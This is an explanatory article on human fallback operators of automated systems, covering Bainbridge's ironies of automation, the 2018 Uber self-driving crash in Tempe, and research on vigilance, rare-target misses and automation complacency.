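# Human fallback operators and the automation they back up

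## What is a human fallback expected to do?

Many automated systems, from airliners and power stations to cars that steer themselves, rely on a person to step in when the machine fails. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator in the driver's seat was looking away from the road. In October 2018 and March 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software responded to readings from a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing their noses down, and the crews could not recover. In June 2009 Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, fell into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

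A fallback operator is a person assigned to detect an automated system's failure and act in its place. Designers sometimes rely explicitly on this person. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that Uber designed its system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision and relied on the operator to intervene.

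The definition includes two jobs, monitoring and takeover. Monitoring means watching the automation, and the world it acts on, closely enough to notice that something is wrong. Takeover is the move from automatic to human control, whether the system prompts it or the person decides on it. A person can be capable of one and still fail at the other. A driver who could have braked in time may never look up, and a pilot who notices within a second that the autopilot has disengaged may not know what to do next.

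### Who watches and who takes over

Driving has the most explicit scheme for dividing the two jobs. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines six levels. A feature's level depends on which parts of the driving it does and which it leaves to a person.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the automation fails |
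|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver, who is driving anyway |
| 1: automation steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 2: automation steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 3: automation does all the driving, in limited conditions | Automation | Person in the driver's seat or at a remote station, on request or when a failure is obvious |
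| 4: as Level 3, and it handles its own failures | Automation | Automation |
| 5: as Level 4, wherever a human could drive | Automation | Automation |

*Levels of Automation*, a public chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, uses the shorter labels "you drive, you monitor" up to Level 2 and "you ride" at Levels 4 and 5.

A Level 3 user need not watch the road but must be ready to take over. They must stay "receptive", which SAE International defines as being able to turn their attention reliably to a stimulus when one arrives. The standard compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored it. If a front tyre bursts and the car lurches left, the user should notice and take over even without a request. They are not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a wing mirror, because that fault does not affect the automation's driving. After the automation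 requests a takeover, it keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 2 driver must monitor the road as well as be ready to take over, even though the automation does most of the steering, braking and accelerating.

Prototypes are hard to place in the table because a car intended to eventually need no driver still carries one during testing. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) gives separate advice for these "in-vehicle fallback test drivers". Uber's operator had this kind of job, and she had to watch the road as a Level 2 driver does, whatever level the finished car might have reached.

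All these roles are defined by what a person is expected to do. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead) is running is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. The levels assign the work but don't address whether a person can do it. Psychologists were asking that question about control rooms long before it arose for cars.

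### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known answer is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper is mostly about process plants, where control-room operators keep an industrial process running within its limits, but it also takes some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

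She began with designers, who will try to get rid of operators if they think of them as unreliable and inefficient. But designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers can also automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought much about supporting. These usually include dealing with abnormal conditions, because it is hard to write instructions for a fault that nobody has foreseen.

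Taking over a process by hand needs manual skill, which decays without use. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators used the fewest possible actions, and the output moved smoothly to its new level; with inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. Disuse most affects the fine judgement of how far to move a control and when, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. After taking over, such an operator makes a correction, has to wait to see its effect, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from the correction. Fixing their own control errors also adds to their work. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong with the process, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

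Something very similar happened on the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, one of the accidents that Strauch's 2017 reassessment, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, considers alongside Bainbridge's argument. The captain and his deputy gave the ship's automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, then widened its steering limits, which silenced an alarm and made the steering worse. They handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the ship was making larger and larger turns. The mate switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators are generally told to do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections enlarged the swings until the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured. The accident shouldn't be put down only to rusty skills, because the mate did not know what settings he had inherited, and even a very good helmsman would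 have misunderstood the situation from the start.

Bainbridge treated that picture as a separate requirement and split it into two kinds of knowledge. One is long-term understanding of how the plant behaves, which an operator needs to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault. People build this knowledge by applying it and seeing whether it worked, and they retrieve it less efficiently when they seldom need it. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because much of it will not make sense to trainees and they will remember little of it. In 1983, she reported an existing concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of staff would not have that manual experience.

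The other kind is knowledge of what the process is doing now. Besides the current readings, an operator in control has predictions and half-made decisions about the next stretch of work. These take time to form. Bainbridge gives the example of manual operators, who might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get the feel of the plant. An operator who has been watching and must act quickly in an emergency has no time to prepare like this, and has to act on minimum information until they have had time to check and think.

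Giving the operator only the monitoring, with instructions to call a supervisor if anything looks wrong, doesn't avoid these problems, because the supervisor's skills fade too. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost at once in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the alarms meant a break in the flow of oil inside the pipe, and they kept believing this for over 17 hours. They called in supervisors, who agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Twice the operators ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which sent more oil out through the hole. Strauch, who took part in the NTSB's investigations of both this spill and the *Crown Princess* accident, cited the spill as an example of the supervisor problem that Bainbridge had described.

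Citing laboratory research on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for unlikely faults, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The company also asks the operator to check the work of a computer it installed because the computer does the job better. When a computer makes fully specified decisions faster than a person can, and uses more variables, the person cannot verify them as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to say why the operator's judgement should override the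 computer's when they disagree.

The operator may not be able to see a fault until late, because a controller that corrects for every disturbance keeps the readings near their targets while the fault grows. Bainbridge called this camouflage, since the trend becomes visible only when it is already beyond control. She recommended that the automation also monitor the variables for unusual movements, and that it fail obviously rather than gradually.

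An autopilot can camouflage a problem by correcting for it, as happened on a Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco in 1985. One of the four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, and the uneven thrust began to turn the nose. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger control inputs, so the flight still looked normal. When the autopilot could correct no further and was no longer flying the aircraft, the 747 went into a steep spiral dive that the pilots did not at first understand. They recovered and landed. The investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor his instruments properly. Strauch noted that they did not discuss how hard it is to monitor an automated system for hours.

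Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. People usually expect reliable automation to let a company spend less on its operators. But operators get almost no practice at thinking about and controlling a plant that rarely needs them, while those at a plant whose alarms sound all day get plenty.

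Bainbridge built her argument from studies of its separate steps and gave no figures for how often takeovers fail. Some of the results she reported also show benefits from automation. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots dealing with an emergency planned more deeply when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. Whether automation saves or drains attention seems to depend on how busy the person is.

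### Attention, knowledge and skill, and time

A fallback operator therefore needs attention, knowledge, skill and time. Without attention, nobody notices the failure. The operator must also have an accurate idea of what the system does and what state it is in, and the practised ability to control it. The useful measure of time is the time budget, the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which action still helps.

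A fallback operator needs time, attention and manual skill, and a shortage of one tends to use up another. An operator whose attention has lapsed needs time to rebuild a picture of what the system is doing, and one with poor manual skill has to divert attention to correcting their own corrections. Automation that camouflages a fault also leaves less time to respond, because it delays the first usable sign. Plant operators allowed themselves a quarter to half an hour to build this picture, while a Level 3 car must give the driver several seconds after its takeover request. The figures aren't directly comparable, since there is much less to grasp in a stretch of road than in a chemical plant, but the driver also has to build a picture before acting.

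Bainbridge concluded that manual shutdown is usable if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A process that can fail within a few seconds without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

Safety engineers often treat the human operator as a protection layer, meaning a safeguard credited with stopping an accident if the safeguards before it fail. A second layer is most useful when its failures are independent of the first layer's, because an accident then requires two unrelated failures on the same occasion, which is much rarer than either alone. Two pumps on separate power supplies meet this condition, but if they share a cable, a single fault can stop both, however reliable each pump is. Bainbridge's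 argument describes something like this dependence between the automation and its human backup. Long periods of reliable running wear down the operator's attention and skill, so the person is least prepared when the rare failure comes, and the conditions that cause the automation to fail may be hard for people as well.

### How the argument has held up

Thirty-four years later, Strauch judged that the ironies "remain unresolved". His most telling evidence is that pilots repeated the same error in three accidents. In 1984 a DC-10 ran off a runway in New York, in 2009 a Boeing 737 crashed on approach to Amsterdam, and in 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco. In all three, the pilots had left the speed to the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. The autothrottle had malfunctioned in the first two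 accidents. At San Francisco it had stopped controlling speed after a pilot reduced thrust by hand, a design feature that neither the pilots nor their instructors knew about. The error recurred even though commercial aviation circulates its accident reports worldwide so that pilots do not repeat each other's errors.

Strauch also thought the problem had grown in one respect. Designers kept adding more functions than operators needed or companies could afford to teach, so people could qualify on a system without really understanding it. He cited a 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration review, which found that pilots often learned the automation by themselves on ordinary flights.

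Such cases can establish only so much, because Strauch chose accidents that matched his argument, and a crew that catches a failing autothrottle in time leaves no accident to investigate. He also acknowledges that the overall record has improved. Around 1983, it was not unusual for the United States to have two or three major air transport accidents a year; when Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident was the one at San Francisco. He credited more reliable equipment, better procedures, oversight and training, and systems that warn crews of nearby terrain and conflicting traffic. This improvement does not contradict Bainbridge, who was writing about what happens to the operator once the automation has failed and did not suggest that automated plants would fail more often, but it does mean that an industry can become much safer with the ironies still in place.

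Strauch doubted that human fallback operators would go away. He expected regulators and the public to keep demanding a human backup until developers can give credible assurance that a system is free of faults, which he called impossible for at least the near term.

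## Why was the Uber test driver not watching the road?

Uber put a human backup in its self-driving test cars because their software was still in development and would make mistakes. On Sunday 18 March 2018, the backup was Rafaela Vasquez, 44, who was alone in a modified Volvo XC90 on an 11.2-mile test loop through Tempe. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when, at 9:58 pm, it hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Herzberg died at the scene.

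Vasquez was looking down at the bottom of the centre console for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her and that Uber had done too little to prevent such a lapse or make up for it.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and by the time it predicted that she would be in the car's path, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set.

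The problem was how the software predicted movement. It gave each object a likely goal based on its class and combined this with the object's recent positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's recent positions and started again. Herzberg's class kept changing as she walked across the road, so the software repeatedly predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the adjacent lane. The designers had also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

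The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data and from a camera that faced the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Class switches several times between unknown object and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle | Looking down |
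| 1.5 | Class changes to unknown object, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

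The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had built in the one-second delay, known as action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

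Even without the delay, the software could not have prevented the crash with only 1.2 seconds left. Uber limited both how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. The maximum was 0.71 g, although police found that the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. At the fastest rate allowed, the brakes would have taken about 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g (calculated from Uber's two limits). Braking without the delay could still have reduced the speed of the impact. Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking might also have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

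That left emergency braking to Vasquez, and the car gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system had signalled that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, logged the event and switched the system back on. So she could take over when alerted, but to avoid Herzberg she had to notice the danger herself.

### What Vasquez was doing

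Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Its three-week training course included a closed track where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. She and other operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road, so the operators were better prepared for this hazard than the software was. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and fatigue. It also ruled out drugs and alcohol, based on a police expert's examination at the scene. Nobody tested her, although Uber's policy required a test after a crash.

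Operators had to watch the road and the system with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But the cabin video shows that Vasquez spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In about the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. The five-second look that ended just before the crash was fairly ordinary for that trip.

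The driver told the NTSB that she had been using the dashboard tablet, which operators used to log events, and that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it since the disengagement 19 minutes before the crash. Cabin video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the console. According to the streaming company's records, a television show was playing on her account from 9:16 pm until 9:59 pm. *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018) identifies the show as *The Voice* and reports a police estimate that she looked up half a second before the crash. The NTSB put it at about one second.

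Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work phone showing the messaging program Uber's staff used, and that the television show was playing on her personal phone, which she was not watching. This differs from her first account, and the NTSB's evidence points the other way, but that evidence is incomplete. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the video shows the direction of her gaze but not the screen, and the streaming records show only that the programme was playing. She wasn't looking at the road in either case, so the difference matters more for how much blame she deserves, because checking an employer's messages, unlike watching a talent show, is a distraction that comes with the job.

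### One operator and little supervision

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other sat beside them with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. Uber then fitted the tablet, which simplified note-taking, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. This let the company run more cars. Vasquez began her training as a note-taker and switched to the combined job on 25 October, just under five months before the crash.

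Removing the second operator added to the remaining operator's work, since she now had to look away from the road whenever she logged something. It also left no one else watching the road and, as the NTSB pointed out, took away a reminder of what she was there to do. An operator is unlikely to watch television for half an hour at the wheel with a colleague in the next seat.

Uber prohibited phone use, and operators knew it. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes Vasquez driving out of the company's garage that night past a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". But Uber did little to find out whether operators obeyed. Supervisors could watch the cabin video but told investigators they rarely did. They usually checked it after someone reported that an operator had broken a rule. No colleague had ever reported Vasquez, and by then she was working alone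 in the car. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at her video before the crash.

Even with these occasional checks, Uber caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Its rules called for dismissal, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. The real number was probably higher, since Uber seldom checked unless it already suspected something. The company had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan for changing its testing in response to such findings. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty.

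### How much time did she have?

Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Herzberg becomes visible in video from the car's forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than in the video. Police also placed an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle on the road, and a second officer driving the car could see her from 637 feet away. Seeing her was easier than seeing Herzberg would have been for Vasquez, because the second officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

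The NTSB used a stricter starting point, the moment the car left a long curve. When the radar detected Herzberg, the car was still at the end of that curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane. It left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with 243 feet to go, just as Herzberg entered the lane beside it. By then, an attentive driver would normally have been scanning that part of the road. The first usable sign of trouble therefore came between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact.

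The time available to react also depends on how long the car takes to stop, which is about 2.1 seconds when braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the radar detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. It summarised this as 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond.

These figures appear to come from subtracting the whole stopping time from the time to impact. That understates the margin, because a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed. A 2.1-second stop therefore covers as much road as about 1.1 seconds of normal driving, and 3.9 minus 1.1 leaves a margin of about 2.8 seconds. This is simple arithmetic, not an NTSB finding. Using distance gives nearly the same answer: the car needs about 70 feet to stop,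 and the remaining 173 feet take about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, as the NTSB concluded. But the time to react was so short that a two-second look at the tablet, which was part of the job, could have used up most of it. An operator who followed every rule might still have hit Herzberg if she had been logging an event at the wrong moment, though probably at a lower speed.

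By the time Vasquez looked up, the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and needed about 65 feet to stop, even with no reaction time (this is again a calculation). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. It isn't reasonable if the response has to begin with the alert, but Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road, and someone watching it would have had a few seconds to respond.

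### Her fault or a predictable lapse?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by not assessing its risks properly, not supervising its operators effectively, and not having adequate means of dealing with automation complacency. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to Uber's poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

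The NTSB put the operator first among the causes of the crash, but it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, asked why anyone would behave like this and pointed to the 73 trips she had made without trouble. He thought Uber had become complacent too, since it stopped using a second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

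There is a reasonable case for holding Vasquez responsible. She set up the phone before the drive began, so her attention did not simply drift after a dull hour on the road. The NTSB described her 26.5-second look as deliberate. Drivers of ordinary cars also use phones, so phone use alone does not show that the automation caused her inattention. However, her many earlier trips may have led her to think that using a phone would be safe. Footage of those trips could help settle this by showing whether she watched the road in her first weeks and gradually stopped, but the NTSB analyzed her gaze only on the last trip.

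How long Vasquez looked away from the road is better evidence that the automation played a part. In an ordinary car, a driver who looks away for 26.5 seconds will probably drift out of the lane well before the end and be frightened into looking up. Vasquez looked away for that long on the first lap and nothing happened, because the car steered itself. The automation had removed the immediate consequence of not watching, but in rare situations the driver still needed to be watching.

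It seems fair to say both that Vasquez chose to have the phone out and that Uber should have expected some operator to do so. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe alone and had already caught 18 people breaking the same rule. A plan that relied on every operator paying attention on every trip was unsound. Other companies may have had the same problem. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as chairman of the NTSB, Sumwalt (2019) said that the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests.

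### Changes at Uber and the criminal case

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph and put a second person back in every car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut the time an operator could spend in the driver's seat from 10 hours to 4 per shift, with a break after 2.

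Uber changed the software so that less depended on the operator. It removed action suppression, and the car would now brake hard even if braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The software now kept an object's recent positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also worked with Volvo to keep the factory warning and braking systems switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That is encouraging, although Uber was testing the software on a crash it had already studied in detail.

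Uber never faced criminal charges. Prosecutors in Yavapai County took the case because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest. KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* reported that they found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death* dates the letter with their finding to 4 March 2019. In 2020 Uber announced that it was selling its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

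Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Under the plea, the court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

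## Why do people stop watching automation that rarely fails?

The NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Psychologists have studied three possible causes of such lapses: people detect less the longer they watch, they become less ready to report things they seldom see, and they learn to trust equipment that keeps working. All three could affect the same driver, but researchers can separate them in experiments because their effects differ. The strain of watching should build up within one shift, rarity can make people miss a hazard they are looking straight at, and people who trust the equipment have a reason to look elsewhere.

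### Time on watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol aircraft missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock with a blank face and one pointer, which moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the other three. This fall in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from the same line of research.

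Psychologists still disagree about why people's attention lapses. Some hold that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than it recovers. Others think the task demands so little that people stop engaging with it, or that they still have the attention but spend more and more of it on their own thoughts. If watching depletes attention, making the task more demanding should worsen performance, but if people are bored, giving them a little more to do should help.

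In one experiment, drivers spent 40 minutes monitoring a simulated partially automated car for hazards it might fail to handle. They became worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on, did worse when the monitoring was more demanding, and reported stress and a high workload. These results fit depletion better than boredom. The reports of strain are probably the stronger evidence, since almost any theory predicts that people do worse at a harder task. Mind-wandering is difficult to rule out, because monitoring may tire people and so make their minds wander.

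The vigilance decrement is too small to be the whole explanation, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught more than 70% of the jumps in their last half-hour. It also can't explain why the Tempe operator set up her phone before the drive began.

### Rare signals

Someone searching for a target can score a hit by reporting one that is there, or miss it. They can also raise a false alarm by reporting one that isn't there. Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The response criterion, written c, measures how much evidence they want before they say "yes". If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, then

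d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A person who raises their criterion misses more targets and gives fewer false alarms, even if their eyesight and skill are unchanged.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and gave up sooner on pictures without one. In Mackworth's test, a double jump lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse was enough to miss it. In screening tasks, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays up until the searcher moves on, so the higher miss rate needs another explanation.

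People might behave like this because it reduces their total number of mistakes. Suppose someone starts with a 7% miss rate and a 7% false-alarm rate (the second figure is invented), so that d′ is about 2.95 and c is zero. If they raise their criterion until they miss 30% of targets, their false-alarm rate drops to about 0.8%. Over 1,000 pictures, ten of them with targets, the original criterion produces about 0.7 misses and 69 false alarms, while the stricter one produces three misses and between seven and eight false alarms. The total falls from about 70 mistakes to about 10, which is an improvement unless a miss is more than about 27 times as bad as a false alarm, as it clearly is when the target is a bomb in a suitcase or a pedestrian in the road.

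The published experiments mostly fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion (1.8 standard deviations) but no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and the true effect is smaller. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Some misses may also be slips of the hand by people used to pressing "no". In one set of experiments, letting people correct their last answer removed the effect, but this didn't work for realistic X-ray images of luggage.

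The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation of "no target" strengthens the habit of answering "no", and that laboratory studies with such feedback may therefore overstate the effect in jobs that lack it. A driver supervising automation probably gets similar feedback, because each time the car carries on safely without their help, they see immediately that they didn't need to act.

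People miss even highly dangerous road hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined two sets of data on dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. One group of drivers had judged whether each clip showed a hazard that needed an immediate response, and another had rated how dangerous the clips looked. With feedback after each clip, people missed hazards in the quarter rated most dangerous at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. Without feedback, the overall effect of rarity was much smaller.

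Automation failures can be far rarer than one in 25, but few experiments go below 1%. To study rarer events, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because some items may also have been harder to see than others.

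In all these experiments, people were looking at the screen. So the rarity of failures can help explain why a driver who faces the road fails to react, but not why a driver would look at a phone.

### Learned trust

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people neglect automation when they have other things to do. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the routine's reliability was constant, either high (it caught about 88% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For others it switched between the two every 10 minutes.

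After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while those using automation with variable reliability caught roughly four-fifths. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, regardless of the automation's reliability. So they were able to do the monitoring, and time on watch alone didn't explain the misses. People with other tasks seem to have given their attention to the ones that weren't automated.

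Because the experimenters controlled the automation, this is good evidence that its behaviour caused the neglect. The evidence that high reliability was responsible is weaker, since people also did badly when the automation's reliability was constantly low. Perhaps a change in reliability reminded people to check. The experiment also compressed years of experience into two hours, and its automation failed far more often than a car's or an airliner's would.

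In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They grouped it with automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong, and traced both to how people divide their attention. In their model, when someone checks less and nothing bad happens, they check even less. This learning happens over weeks or years, unlike the vigilance decrement, which starts afresh with each watch.

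### When is looking away a mistake?

This kind of trust may be reasonable. Suppose an automated car fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000, at random. An operator who makes 500 trips a year will wait 20 years on average for the first failure, and 78% of operators will complete five years without seeing one. Yet a company with 250 such operators should expect 12 or 13 failures a year, so it needs every operator to keep watching, even though most of them have never seen a failure.

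An operator's own experience is also weaker evidence of safety than it may feel. The Tempe operator had completed her route 73 times. Even if none of those trips had a failure, they would rule out only failure rates above about one in 25 trips, with 95% confidence. An operator who relaxes after a few months is treating a short run of good luck as if it showed that the system was very safe.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000, that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look at each according to how likely it is to go wrong, how quickly it can change and how serious a miss would be. A person who did this perfectly would seldom look at something reliable and would sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, researchers first have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look, and then show that the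 person looked less often.

The 1993 experiment does not pass this test, because it measured which failures people caught and not where they looked. Its participants may have divided their attention sensibly. Later experiments came closer. They gave people a computer that diagnosed faults, and the researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis. Many people checked fewer readings than they needed to, so the objection does not explain all of the apparent complacency.

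The time available to react gives a rough standard for how often a driver needs to look up. In Tempe it was 2 to 4 seconds, and a driver who looks up less often than that can miss a similar hazard altogether, however reliable the car is. Much of the risk falls on other people, so a look at the phone can be too long by any standard an employer or the public would accept, even when the driver finds the phone interesting enough to justify what seems a tiny risk.

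### Glances on real roads

In naturalistic studies, cameras in cars record people's ordinary driving. In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed. Drivers looked at the road less, and took longer glances at things unrelated to driving, before switching it off than afterwards. Part of this difference may come from why they switched it off, because a driver who sees a tricky junction ahead will both take over and look at the road.

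The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has followed drivers over longer periods. In a four-week trial reported in 2021, drivers using Volvo's partial automation were more than twice as likely to use a phone or take both hands off the wheel at the end as at the beginning. Learned trust would explain why the same drivers changed over weeks, although they may also have been getting used to the car or the cameras. In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Over time they learned when the warnings came and how to respond just enough to stop them escalating, which looks more like managing a nuisance than letting their attention drift.

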